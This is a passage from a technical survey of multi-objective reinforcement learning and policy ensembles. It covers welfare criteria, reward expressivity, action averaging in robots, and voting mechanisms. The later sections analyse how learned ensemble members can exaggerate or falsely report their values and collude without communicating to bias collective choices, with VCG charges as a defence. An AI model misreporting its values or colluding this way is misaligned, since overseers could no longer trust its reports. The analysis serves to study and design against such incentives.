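Suppose an agent acts twice, and each time gives one unit of reward to one of two objectives. The product of the realized returns is 1 if each objective gets a unit and 0 otherwise. If the agent sees the same state both times and has no memory, it can only choose objective 1 with some fixed probability p. The product is then 1 with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2. An agent that remembers its first choice can always get a product of 1 by choosing the other objective the second time.

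A step counter would be enough here, since the agent could always serve objective 1 first and objective 2 second. The counter no longer helps if chance decides which objective gets the first unit. Fan and colleagues extend this case to n objectives. Chance gives one of them a unit, and the agent then chooses one objective to leave out while the others get a unit each. Without a record of which objective got the first unit, the agent has a 1/n chance of leaving out the right one, so with ten objectives its expected score is 0.1 instead of 1.

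The usual remedy is to add the accrued reward, meaning each objective's total so far, to the state. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, then convert u into an ordinary reward. At each step the agent receives

u( accrued + r ) − u( accrued )

where r is the new reward vector. These differences add up to u(G) by the end of the episode. In the two-step case, the first unit earns 0, and the second earns 1 only if it goes to the objective that has nothing. The product under ESR therefore passes the planning test if the state includes the accrued totals, and fails it otherwise.

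The larger state can require a great deal of computation. If an agent hands out one unit per step to ten objectives, there are more than 12 billion possible sets of totals after 50 steps. Fan and colleagues also prove that maximizing expected Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the returns, is APX-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best score in every case, even in a small deterministic environment. Their proof turns the problem of dividing indivisible goods fairly into a reinforcement-learning task where each step presents one item and the agent's action decides who gets it.

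SER needs no such record. In the two-step case, tossing a fair coin at each step gives expected returns of (1, 1) and a product of 1, although half the episodes give both units to the same objective. For a concave u, an algorithm can find the best randomized policy efficiently by searching over occupancy measures. But the states are no longer separate problems, because the value of an extra unit for objective 1 in one state depends on how much the policy yields on average for objective 1 in the other states. The agent therefore can't improve its choices one state at a time, as it does in Q-learning.

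Learning under SER is also statistically harder. The correct direction for a policy update depends on the true expected returns, and putting noisy estimates of them into a nonlinear function gives a biased result, even if the estimates themselves are unbiased. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this bias makes ordinary policy-gradient methods need far more data than with a single reward. It corrects the bias by efficiently simulating very large batches of data, and recovers the usual rate, at which halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

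*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds how much Nash welfare an agent loses while it learns, and these bounds grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Part of that growth comes from measuring Nash welfare as a product, which can be as large as Hⁿ for n returns of up to H each.

### What a single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a Markov reward can't in general replace the nonlinear criteria. Suppose a rule ranks all policies by their expected returns on k rewards. If some Markov reward produces the same ranking, with the same states, transitions and discount factor, then a weighted sum of the k rewards does too. Apart from degenerate cases, no Markov reward can therefore reproduce the rankings given by the product under SER, the rule that helps the worst-off objective, strict priorities, constraints,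 or the number of objectives that reach a target.

The theorem is plausible because the returns on the objectives and on the single reward are all linear in the occupancy measure. If two policies have the same expected return on every objective, the rule ranks them equally, so the single reward must also give them equal returns. A linear function that changes only when at least one of k other linear functions changes must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

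Skalse and Abate describe their result as analogous to Harsanyi's, but it doesn't follow directly from his. Harsanyi's theorem covers every lottery over finitely many outcomes, whereas theirs covers only the lotteries that policies can produce in one environment. Their result also doesn't assume ex ante Pareto, so some weights may be zero or negative.

A second theorem concerns realized returns on a single reward. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and another Markov reward ranks every possible trajectory in the same order, its returns are a positive multiple of the original returns plus a constant. No Markov reward on the original states can therefore make an agent maximize the expected logarithm of the original return, or the expectation of any other standard risk-averse function of it.

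These results depend on defining a task as a ranking of all policies. If a task were defined only by a single best policy, the theorems would fail for deterministic policies, because a reward can make any one of them uniquely optimal. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter definition by pointing out that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

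Their informal explanation is less convincing. They suggest that no Markov reward can express the goal of helping the worst-off objective because the best choice may depend on what the agent has already earned. That is true of realized returns, but their rules use expected returns, for which a randomized memoryless policy is always enough. A Markov reward can't express these rules because they can rank a coin toss strictly above both of its outcomes, which is impossible under a Markov reward since some deterministic policy is always optimal.

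### The dispute over scalar rewards

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. The reward is a scalar, which they said can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and risk-averse or risk-seeking utilities. They regarded multi-objective learning as a special case of maximizing reward, and expected a solution to the general problem to cover it.

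Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar case is a special case of the vector one, since a single number is a vector of length one. They argue that weighted sums miss some trade-offs and that no single number can represent strict priorities. They also point out that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when its goals change, while one that has seen only the total has no basis for doing so.

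Silver and colleagues are right that a scalar reward can express risk-averse utilities, but only if the state includes the reward accrued so far. Vamplew and colleagues are right that a scalar reward cannot express strict priorities. They could have added the product of expected returns, used as a utility under the scalarized expected returns (SER) criterion, which a scalar reward cannot express even with a larger state. Their argument from concave regions of the Pareto front is weaker, because randomized policies remove those regions.

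None of this refutes the main hypothesis, which is about the abilities that maximizing reward can produce, not about whether every preference fits into one number. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal drives, much as evolution produced separate drives such as hunger and thirst in animals by selecting only for reproduction. But they think building the objectives in directly is more practical.

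Vamplew and colleagues also argue from safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for collecting round pebbles and ends up inventing technologies or founding a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and consumes every available resource to make paperclips. They recommend keeping the objectives separate so that people can see which trade-off a system made and adjust it afterwards. This would make mistakes easier to find, but a vector of rewards doesn't determine how to trade one objective against another. Someone still has to choose u, and a bad choice can be as dangerous as a badly chosen reward.

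### Learning to maximize Nash welfare

Although the exact problem is intractable, Fan and colleagues offer an approximate method, Welfare Q-learning. For each state and action, it stores a vector Q(s, a) with one estimated future return per objective. After t steps, the agent takes the action with the highest

W( accrued + γᵗ Q(s, a) )

where W is Nash welfare. The updates resemble those of ordinary Q-learning, except that the agent passes back a whole vector from the next state, choosing the action there with the highest W(Q(s′, a′)).

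In the two-step case, suppose the state includes the step number and there is no discounting. At the second step, the two actions tie under the stored values, because one unit for either objective leaves the other at zero. If the method breaks this tie in favour of objective 1, the predicted return is (2, 0) for starting with objective 1 and (1, 1) for starting with objective 2. The agent therefore starts with objective 2. At the next step it has accrued (0, 1), so it serves objective 1 and reaches the best possible score.

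The method is approximate because the stored values assume an agent that ignores the rewards it has already accrued, while the real agent takes them into account. Like egocentric Q-values, these values are based on future behaviour that may not occur. Fan and colleagues treat them as estimates of a lower bound on what the agent can achieve.

The proof that the values converge seems to have a gap. It relies on a lemma that each update brings any two tables of values closer together, but the lemma fails when two actions nearly tie. Suppose the next state offers two actions with values (10, 1) and (1, 10). If one table raises the 10 in the first vector to 10.1, the method passes back (10.1, 1), and if another table instead raises the 10 in the second, it passes back (1, 10.1). The tables differed by only 0.1, but the updated values differ by about 9 before discounting.

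Fan and colleagues tested Welfare Q-learning in two small grid worlds, one where a taxi served passengers on several routes and one where an agent gathered gold, gems and swords. They compared it with the best linear weights they could find, with a policy that used the same Q-values but ignored accrued reward, and with a schedule that switched between specialists for each objective. Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare in both worlds, averaged over 50 runs.

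Linear weights produced the most deliveries in the taxi world but the lowest Nash welfare, because no weights made the taxi serve every route. After a search for the best switching interval, the schedule came close to Welfare Q-learning in the taxi world, but it did clearly worse at gathering resources because each specialist ignored other resources nearby. When the experimenters raised the value of swords to 50, the linear agent switched to swords and neglected gems, while the Nash agent kept roughly the same balance. The main weakness of Welfare Q-learning was slower learning as the number of objectives grew.

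### Recent methods and results

Nash welfare belongs to a family of scores that can give more or less weight to equality. *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), a replication study, describes this family, α-fairness, which adds up xᵢ^(1−α)/(1 − α) over the objectives, or log xᵢ when α = 1. It equals the plain sum at α = 0 and Nash welfare at α = 1, and approaches the minimum as α grows. For example, returns of (9, 1) score higher than (4, 4) under the plain sum, the two tie at α = 0.5, and (4, 4) scores higher at any larger α.

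Generalized Gini welfare functions, another family, sort the returns and give the largest weight to the lowest. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on expected returns, (10, 0) scores 2, (4, 4) scores 4 and the coin toss scores 5. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) shows how the accrued reward can change the choice. Suppose the agent has already earned (10, 0) and must choose between adding (0, 10) and adding (5, 5). These options score 2 and 5 on future reward alone, but their totals, (10, 10) and (15, 5), score 10 and 7.

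Siddique and colleagues also prove that the convex coverage set always contains a policy with the highest Gini score. This holds if policies may randomize, but not among the three deterministic policies in the example, where the set contains only the extremes, which score 2, while (4, 4) scores 4.

They trained networks that take the weights as an input, and tested them on balancing two endangered species, gathering resources and advertising seven products. Their methods reached higher Gini scores than three existing methods in every domain. In the species task, adding accrued reward to the state raised the score, and learning a randomized policy raised it further. The existing methods didn't train on the Gini score, so their lower results are unsurprising. Comparing the new versions with each other gives better evidence that including accrued reward and randomizing the policy help.

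Kim and colleagues used the same algorithm to train policies from fixed datasets under SER and ESR, which makes the effect of the criterion easier to isolate. In a grid world, a taxi had 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers. Over 100 test episodes, the ESR policy consistently served both groups within an episode. The SER policy served only one group per episode and balanced them only on average, like the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). In one state where the taxi had served group 1 three times, the ESR policy switched to group 2, while the SER policy continued with group 1. In a maze with three objectives, the SER policy had higher average returns than the ESR policy, but its returns varied much more between episodes.

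Their algorithm can also apply one nonlinear function to each episode's returns and a second to the resulting averages. This gives an engineer intermediate options, but it can violate both independence and ex ante Pareto. Suppose the first function takes the square root of each return and the second adds up the logarithms of the averages. Each objective's average root is 1.58 under the coin toss and 2 under the compromise, so the rule chooses the compromise, (4, 4), even though it gives both objectives a lower expected return. The rule also ranks the coin toss strictly above either of its results, which independence forbids.

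Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can require several criteria at once. They simulated a month of work in which three employees of different skill shared three toxic tasks. A high dose in one day does immediate harm, while a high monthly total and a high average over many months each do a different kind of harm. The scores fell steeply around a daily dose of 25 and a monthly dose of 400. The policy trained under ESR rotated the workers and kept each near the monthly limit. The SER policy protected the two most experienced workers and overexposed the third. A policy trained on the product of all three scores overexposed the third worker even more often.

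The experiment shows that a nonlinear score need not be egalitarian. Its score levels off at high doses, so more exposure for a worker already far over the limit barely lowers it. The experiment is poor evidence of a difference between SER and ESR, however. Under the study's formula, a worker exactly at the monthly limit scores 0.5, so keeping all three workers there scores 1.5. Protecting two and letting the third go far over the limit scores almost 2, whether the formula uses average or realized doses. Each criterion also had its own training algorithm and only three random seeds, so the rotating policy probably reflects how well its algorithm learned rather than which policy scores best under ESR.

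## Averaging continuous actions when members favour different manoeuvres

The ensembles described so far choose from a list of actions, and L and R have no average. Controlling a car or a robot arm instead requires a number, such as a steering angle or the torque on a joint. Numbers can be averaged, so an engineer can skip the Q-values and average the actions that the members propose, but the result may be an action that no member would take.

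### An obstacle in the road

Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle. Member 1 steers at about −1 (left) and member 2 at about +1 (right). Each member's policy is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. The car hits the obstacle at any steering angle between −0.5 and 0.5. Both sides are safe, so the members may well share a goal and make no errors.

The average of their proposals is close to 0, so the car almost certainly crashes. Drawing one member at random leads to a crash only if that member strays 2.5 standard deviations towards the obstacle, which happens about 0.6% of the time. (The ensemble has to keep the same member until the car is past, or it may swerve both ways.)

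The logarithmic pool does almost as badly as the average. A weighted product of Gaussians is another Gaussian, with

mean = Σᵢ (wᵢ μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σᵢ (wᵢ/σᵢ²) and variance = 1 / Σᵢ (wᵢ/σᵢ²)

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of member i's policy. With equal weights that sum to 1, the pool has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and it crashes about 99% of the time.

Multiplying Boltzmann policies amounts to adding Q-values, but the Q-values implied by Gaussian policies can't represent an obstacle between two good manoeuvres. At τ = 1, a Gaussian policy corresponds to the Q-value −(a − μᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²), up to a constant, which depends only on how far an action is from the member's favourite. Member 1 therefore values driving straight into the obstacle at −12.5 and swerving right to avoid it at −50.

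Q-values that do record the obstacle might look like this:

| | Left | Straight ahead | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10 | −100 | 8 |
| Member 2 | 7 | −100 | 10 |
| Sum | 17 | −200 | 18 |

The ensemble now swerves right. The problem therefore came from averaging proposals rather than values, since a proposal gives only a member's best action and omits its values for the others. If searching the whole range of angles takes too long, the ensemble can score only the proposed actions, using every member's Q-values.

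Adding values can still bring the car very close to the obstacle. If the members' values for safe angles are −(a + 1)² and −(a − 1)², their sum is −2a² − 2, and the safe angle with the highest sum is at the obstacle's edge. The Q-values also need to reflect the risk of small steering errors.

### When the average is the right action

Averaging proposals works well when the value is concave in the action, meaning its graph has a single peak and curves downwards on both sides. The value of the average action is then at least as high as the average value of the proposed actions. If the proposals differ from the same peak by independent errors, averaging also cancels much of the error, as in Song and colleagues' formula for averaged estimates.

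The average can also be a reasonable compromise between different goals. Suppose one member proposes a speed of 40, another proposes 60, and each member's value falls with the square of the distance from its proposal. The sum of their values is highest at the average, 50. If the second member's value falls four times as fast, the sum is highest at 56, but the average is still 50. Like a vote, the average ignores both the units of reward and the strength of each member's preference.

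Steering angles of −0.6 and +0.6 could be noisy estimates of straight ahead on an open road or two ways around an obstacle, and the proposals alone don't show which.

### Choosing where the proposals cluster

*Ensembles for Continuous Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Duell and Udluft, 2013) adapts majority voting to continuous actions, where ordinary voting fails because two members hardly ever propose exactly the same number. One of its solutions, binning, divides each dimension of the action into equal intervals, finds the interval with the most proposals, and takes either its centre or the mean of the proposals inside it.

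The winning action depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Saphal and colleagues use five bins, which on a range from −1 to 1 puts boundaries at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If four members propose 0.18, 0.19, 0.21 and 0.22 and three propose −0.9, the boundary at 0.2 splits the group of four, and −0.9 wins. This is the same vote-splitting that hurt L when an engineer divided it into two actions. Binning also scales badly. Five intervals for each of six joints give 15,625 bins, so the proposals of five members will rarely fall in the same one.

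Density selection has no boundaries. It gives each proposal aᵢ the score

dᵢ = Σⱼ exp( −‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖² / r² )

where ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖ is the distance between two proposals, and takes the proposal with the highest score. The width r sets how close two proposals must be to support each other. With r = 0.1, the four proposals near 0.2 score about 3.8 each and the three at −0.9 score 3, so the larger group wins.

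Duell and Udluft used a much smaller width, r = 0.001, on actions scaled to run from −1 to 1, and Saphal and colleagues used 0.0001. At r = 0.001, two proposals 0.01 apart add only e⁻¹⁰⁰ to each other's scores, an amount normally lost to rounding. Unless some members agree almost exactly, as they might when several push a control to its limit, every proposal scores 1 and the choice is arbitrary.

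A third method repeatedly computes the mean and discards the proposal furthest from it until two are left. The ensemble then takes one of the two or their average. If three members steer at −1 and two at +1, the mean is −0.2, so the method discards the two proposals at +1 first. With only two members, it discards nothing, and averaging their opposing proposals hits the obstacle.

Duell and Udluft tested their methods on two simulated tasks, swinging a pole upright and adjusting two controls of a gas turbine. For each task they built 500 ensembles of 25 members. Every ensemble swung the pole up, although a single policy could perform badly. All the rules did about equally well, which suggests that the members seldom favoured very different actions. These tasks are therefore a poor test of how the rules perform when members favour very different actions.

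### The median

Saphal and colleagues warn that one extremely biased proposal can pull an average far off. The median is much harder to move. With proposals of −1, −0.9 and +1, the average of −0.3 hits the obstacle, but the median of −0.9 misses it.

In one dimension the median is also strategy-proof if preferences are single-peaked. Hervé Moulin analysed this case in 1980. Suppose three members have preferred speeds of 40, 50 and 60. The third can't raise the median by proposing 100, and proposing less than 50 would only lower it. Under averaging, proposing 100 would raise the speed from 50 to about 63. The median isn't guaranteed to be strategy-proof for steering around an obstacle, because a member that accepts either side has two peaks. With an even number of members, the median is usually halfway between the two middle proposals, so if one member proposes steering left and another proposes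 steering equally far right, the median is 0, which is straight ahead.

With several dimensions, the usual method takes the median of each one separately, which can combine parts of different manoeuvres:

| | Steering | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 swerves left | −1 | 10 |
| Member 2 swerves right | +1 | 10 |
| Member 3 brakes | 0 | 0 |
| Median of each column | 0 | 10 |

All three proposals are safe, but the median drives straight into the obstacle at full speed.

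### Averaging a robot's overlapping plans

Much of the recent evidence about averaging actions comes from robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. Most of these robots have no Q-values, so their engineers can combine only proposals or probabilities.

Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, trained a policy that plans a whole series of movements at once. The robot makes a new plan at every step, so several plans cover the same moment, and it takes their weighted average:

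action = Σᵢ wᵢ aᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−m i)

Here aᵢ is the action that plan i proposes for the current moment, plan 0 is the oldest, and m sets how strongly the average favours older plans. The members of this ensemble are plans that one policy made at different moments, so they share a goal.

Planning ahead helped far more than averaging did. In simulated two-armed tasks, planning 100 steps at a time instead of one raised the success rate from 1% to 44%. Averaging added about 3 percentage points to the best result for this policy and 4 for a simpler network, but it worsened the results of a third method, which copies actions from recorded demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out modelling errors, which copied actions don't have.

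*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that averaging predictions made at different delays gave more accurate actions than a single delayed prediction, which supports the idea that averaging reduces noise. *NestDex* (2026), a system for controlling robot hands, still averages overlapping plans to smooth the transitions between them.

The obstacle problem appears when successive plans take different routes. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of a plan that passes above an obstacle and a newer one that passes below. The paper compares methods on 12 fast-moving simulated tasks, such as throwing and balancing. For each task, the demonstrations came from six separately trained expert policies, which gave the robot several strategies to imitate. Averaging successive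 plans did poorly throughout, even with no planning delay. On real robot arms with 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay, it caused oscillations strong enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

Their alternative, real-time chunking, keeps the part of the old plan that the robot will carry out while it is still computing, and generates the rest of the new plan to fit. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, propose a cheaper method that nudges the new plan towards the unused part of the old one while the policy is generating it. They tested both on ten long tabletop tasks in simulation, with 130 attempts at each task. Jerk measures how abruptly the movement changes where one plan takes over from another:

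| Method | Success rate | Jerk |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to each new plan | 94.8% | 0.195 |
| Average the plans | 82.7% | 0.031 |
| Real-time chunking | 95.1% | 0.090 |
| SEAM | 95.7% | 0.141 |

Averaging gave by far the smoothest movement and the most failures. The other three success rates are too close together to rank.

Incompatible routes probably don't explain all the loss. On the task with the largest gap, Zhan and colleagues found that averaging could blur the timing of contact and delay an accurate grasp. *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* (2025) tested a version of averaging that weights plans by their similarity, which should reduce the influence of a plan that takes a different route. This version still lowered the same robot model's score on long tasks from 95.4 to 90.6. The paper attributes the drop to smoothing, which helps a noisy policy but gradually pulls a precise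 one away from its best current plan.

*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) replaced the average with the median of each coordinate. In one simulated test, a robot had to pick up a can while its cameras returned blank images for two of every seven plans. Its success rate fell from 100% to 51% with averaging and to 69% with the median. Across 25 combinations of settings and levels of corruption, the median was never worse than the average and was significantly better in 15. With uncorrupted images, the effect was small, ranging from 4 percentage points worse to 7 better.

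As long as fewer than half of the plans are corrupted, the median of each coordinate stays within the range of the sound plans. Jiang confirmed this in all 53,704 relevant time steps, whereas the average left that range in 81–93% of them. An action within the range can still be unsafe, as the braking example shows. Jiang also tested the medoid, the proposed action closest to all the others. It always comes from one of the plans, and it did about as well as the median. Neither rule helps if every plan has the same error.

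### Policies that know more than one manoeuvre

A policy can also represent several manoeuvres and choose one before it acts. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) do this in *Diffusion Policy* with a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a plan in small steps. When a robot could go around a T-shaped block on either side to push it, the policy learned both routes and kept to one in each attempt. The random starting noise helps determine which route it takes. The policy is less likely to mix the two routes because it generates a series of actions together.

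Across 15 tasks, the method improved success rates by 46.9% on average over earlier methods. With a real robot arm and block, it succeeded 95% of the time, while the best versions of two earlier methods succeeded 20% and 0%. Those methods also differed in several other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of mixing routes alone.

In *Compose Your Policies!*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025) combine two or three such policies without further training. At each refinement step they average the policies' scores, where a score is the direction in which log-probability rises fastest. This corresponds to a logarithmic pool, but only approximately while the plan still contains noise.

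If each policy used only one side of the obstacle, this method would fail as the Gaussian pool does, because the averaged score points towards 0. But suppose both policies use both routes, with member 1 going left 70% of the time, member 2 going left 40% of the time, and the same spread of 0.2 around each route. Their logarithmic pool then goes left about 56% of the time and crashes only about 0.6%.

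Cao and colleagues report that combining policies improved results in most of their tests. On six simulated two-armed tasks, a policy that used camera images succeeded 46% of the time, one that used three-dimensional point data succeeded 65% of the time, and the combination succeeded 70% of the time. With real robots, the combination placed bottles correctly in 13 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 and 11 for the policies alone.

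The best weights varied by task. In placing a cup, the two policies succeeded 42% and 62% of the time on their own, and the best combination reached 86%. On another task, one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 76% of the time, and at most weights the combination did much worse than the better policy. Cao and colleagues chose the weights by trying several settings and keeping the one with the highest success rate. If the reported scores come from those same trials, part of the gain is due to chance.

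They also tried a "logical OR" rule, which is meant to sample from a mixture of the policies, like a linear pool. For two policies with average success rates of 39% and 30% over four tasks, it reached 64%, compared with 41% for averaged scores. A single draw from a mixture succeeds only as often as its members do on average, so the mixture alone can't explain the improvement. One possible reason is that the robot draws again for each new plan, which can free it when one policy gets stuck, as in the example of the two rooms.

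## Exaggeration by members that learn

All the rules so far use the members' reports as given. That is safe once training has finished, because a frozen member's outputs can't change in response to how the ensemble uses them. It is also safe while a member is learning if its training rewards only accurate prediction. When such a member values R at 30 and then receives 6, the next update moves its estimate towards 6.

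Ensemble members can learn to exaggerate when the values they report are trained to increase their own reward. Suppose each member outputs a number for every action, the ensemble acts on the summed numbers, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever outputs preceded a high reward for that member. This process does not require the numbers to match the member's true values. Members with different goals will often get more reward by exaggerating, although members that share a goal have no incentive to misreport.

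In the three-member example, L, M and R are worth 5, 4 and 0 to members 1 and 2, and 0, 4 and 6 to member 3. Adding honest reports selects M, with a total of 12. If reports have no upper limit, member 3 can make R win by multiplying its values by any number above 4. If it uses a factor of 5, members 1 and 2 can make L win by multiplying their values by more than 10, and member 3 can then raise its factor again. The reports never settle, because whichever action is winning, some member values another action more and can make it win with a large enough factor.

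Now suppose that every report must lie between 0 and 10. If each member gives 10 to its favourite and 0 to the rest, the totals are 20 for L, 0 for M and 10 for R, so the ensemble plays L. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member can do better by changing only its own report. Members 1 and 2 already have their favourite, and member 3 can't lift M or R above 20. Adding these reports amounts to a plurality vote, and the chosen action's total true value falls from 12 to 10. If only member 1 exaggerates, reporting 10, 0 and 0, L still beats M by 15 to 8.

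### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A better voting rule can't fully remove the incentive to exaggerate. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved a theorem about rules that take a ranking from every member and return one option without using chance. If such a rule accepts every possible ranking and at least three options can win, either one fixed member is a dictator or some member can sometimes get an option it prefers by submitting a false ranking.

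Under plurality, members can gain by not voting for their first choice. In the earlier seven-member election, three members rank L first, two rank M first, and two rank R first and M second. L wins if every member votes for its first choice. If the two that rank R first vote for M instead, M wins by four votes to three, and they prefer M to L.

Asking members for Q-values instead of rankings doesn't stop them from misreporting. Gibbard's theorem covers reports of any kind. Under any deterministic rule that isn't dictatorial and has three or more possible results, a member's best report sometimes depends on what the others report. Avoiding this requires changing the premises. Random dictatorship uses chance, the median prevents misreporting when preferences are single-peaked, and majority voting does so when there are only two options. A rule can also charge members for their influence.

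The theorem doesn't show how often a false report benefits the voter, or how hard it is to find one that does. Human voters often know too little about the other ballots to try. Members that train together for millions of steps have many more chances to learn which false reports help them.

### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman built an ensemble whose members learn how to vote. As in their variance-voting experiments, the members are utilitarianism and deontology, each with a credence. Under Nash voting, both theories start an episode with the same voting budget. At each step they give every action a positive or negative vote, and the size of each vote comes out of the budget. The ensemble multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the action with the highest total. A separate neural network casts each theory's votes, and reinforcement learning trains it to earn as much as possible by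 that theory's standard alone. (The name refers to Nash equilibrium, which this training aims for, and not to the Nash product.)

In the classic trolley task, with X people on the main track, both theories learned to use their whole voting budget on the action they preferred, however little they had at stake. The theory with the higher credence therefore won at every value of X. Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw stakes insensitivity. It arises because votes left over at the end of the episode are worthless.

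The double trolley task adds a compromise. The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing:

| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

At X = 10, the plain totals are −5, −3 and −10, so diverting the trolley looks like a reasonable compromise. Apart from minor artifacts, the ensemble never did this under Nash voting. It either pushed the man or did nothing, depending on which theory had the higher credence.

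Reducing the episode to a single vote explains both results. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 60% and puts its whole budget of 1 on its favourite action. That action leads every other by 0.6. Deontology can change the gap between two actions by at most 0.4, whether it votes for one or against the other, so utilitarianism's favourite still wins. With one decision and two theories, Nash voting is majority rule by credence.

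Two changes to the training softened this. In one experiment, each episode contained two classic trolley problems in a row, and the second had a new random X but no new budget. The first decision became somewhat sensitive to stakes, because a theory could now save votes for a more important choice. In the other experiment, on the double trolley task, each network represented utilitarianism, deontology or an artificial third theory, chosen at random, and did not know which theory its opponent represented. When utilitarianism then faced deontology in the test, the ensemble sometimes diverted the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that the lack of compromise comes partly from knowing the opponent too well. In a single vote that knowledge would make no difference, since a theory that puts its whole budget on its favourite action beats any opponent with less credence. It could matter on their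 grid, where an episode takes several moves and a theory has to guess when the opposing votes will come. Imperfect training may also have produced some of the compromises.

These experiments demonstrate learned exaggeration, because the networks learned to cast all-or-nothing votes without being programmed to. They are much weaker evidence about the finer patterns, because Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once and, where the results kept changing during training, chose the plot that seemed to represent the equilibrium best. With two double trolley problems in a row, Nash voting never settled.

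Variance voting avoids learned exaggeration by computing the votes from each theory's Q-values, which training keeps accurate. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that if votes cost the square of their size, the sequence of states is fixed, and each theory may choose only the scale and zero point of its Q-values, then the best choice under Nash voting gives exactly the variance-voting scores. Variance voting responded to X and also diverted the trolley in the double task when the credences were similar.

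However, members compute their votes from the rewards an engineer supplies, so an engineer can still distort the votes by supplying false rewards. If member 1's developer trains it on a reward that values M at 0 instead of 4, variance voting scores L at 1.00 and M at 0.02, and the ensemble switches from M to L. Normalizing the values removes the effect of a false scale, but it does not correct a false value for the compromise, M.

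### Charging members for influence

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, removes the gain from exaggeration by making each member pay for the loss it causes the others. The ensemble still takes the action with the highest reported total. Member i then pays

the highest total the others could have had without i − the others' total under the chosen action

In the example, members 1 and 2 together value L at 10, M at 8 and R at 0. Without member 3 they would have had L. Member 3 therefore faces these charges:

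| | Value to member 3 | Charge | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 6 | 10 | −4 |

Member 3 would be worse off exaggerating to get R than reporting honestly and getting M. Member 1 would also be worse off exaggerating. It pays nothing for M but would pay 3 to force L, reducing its net gain from 4 to 2.

The reason holds for any values. The first term of the charge doesn't depend on member i's report, and subtracting the charge adds the others' total to member i's own value. Member i's net gain is therefore its true value plus the others' reported values, minus a constant. If member i reports honestly, the ensemble maximizes that sum.

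The engineer subtracts a trained member's charge from its reward during training. This works only if the units of reward are fixed. Suppose member 3's developer multiplies its rewards by 5 before training. The member's honest values are now 0, 20 and 30, so the ensemble plays R, and the member still has 20 after the charge of 10. To deter the developer, the charge has to be in something the developer wants to keep, such as money.

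Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply the idea to a company that trains one language model for several paying groups. Each group reports its size and a reward function, and the company maximizes the weighted sum of the rewards minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Without charges, a group gains by understating how much it values its least favourite response, unless it is indifferent between all responses or already values that one at zero. An extended VCG charge makes honest reporting the best strategy. For common penalties, any other charge that achieves this differs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

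They illustrated the result with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and two groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted humorous ones. A group could get a model it preferred by overstating its size or exaggerating how much its reward differed from the other group's. The charge rose by more than this gain, so honest reporting was the best choice in every case. The experimenters set the false reports themselves, so the simulation shows that exaggeration can get a group a model it prefers, but not that a group would discover this.

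The protection also requires more training, because calculating each group's exact charge means training another model without that group. Five groups need five extra training runs. The method relies on summing the groups' values, so it doesn't extend to objectives such as Nash welfare. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) adds that VCG assumes each agent has one fixed set of values, whereas a language model's preferences can change with its prompt. An agent that reports its values under one prompt but experiences the result under another may honestly report the wrong values.

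### Collusion and copies

VCG protects against members that exaggerate alone, but not against members that exaggerate together. Suppose members 1 and 2 each report 9 for L instead of 5. L now beats M by 18 to 12. Neither member pays anything, because L would still beat M by 9 to 8 if either one's reports were removed. Each gets 5 from L instead of 4 from M, while the true total drops from 12 to 10.

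Such members don't need to communicate. If both happen to learn to report 9, neither can gain by going back to 5, so this is another Nash equilibrium. An honest report is always among a member's best under VCG, but training can settle on a different report that does equally well against the others. A developer who supplies several members can arrange this deliberately.

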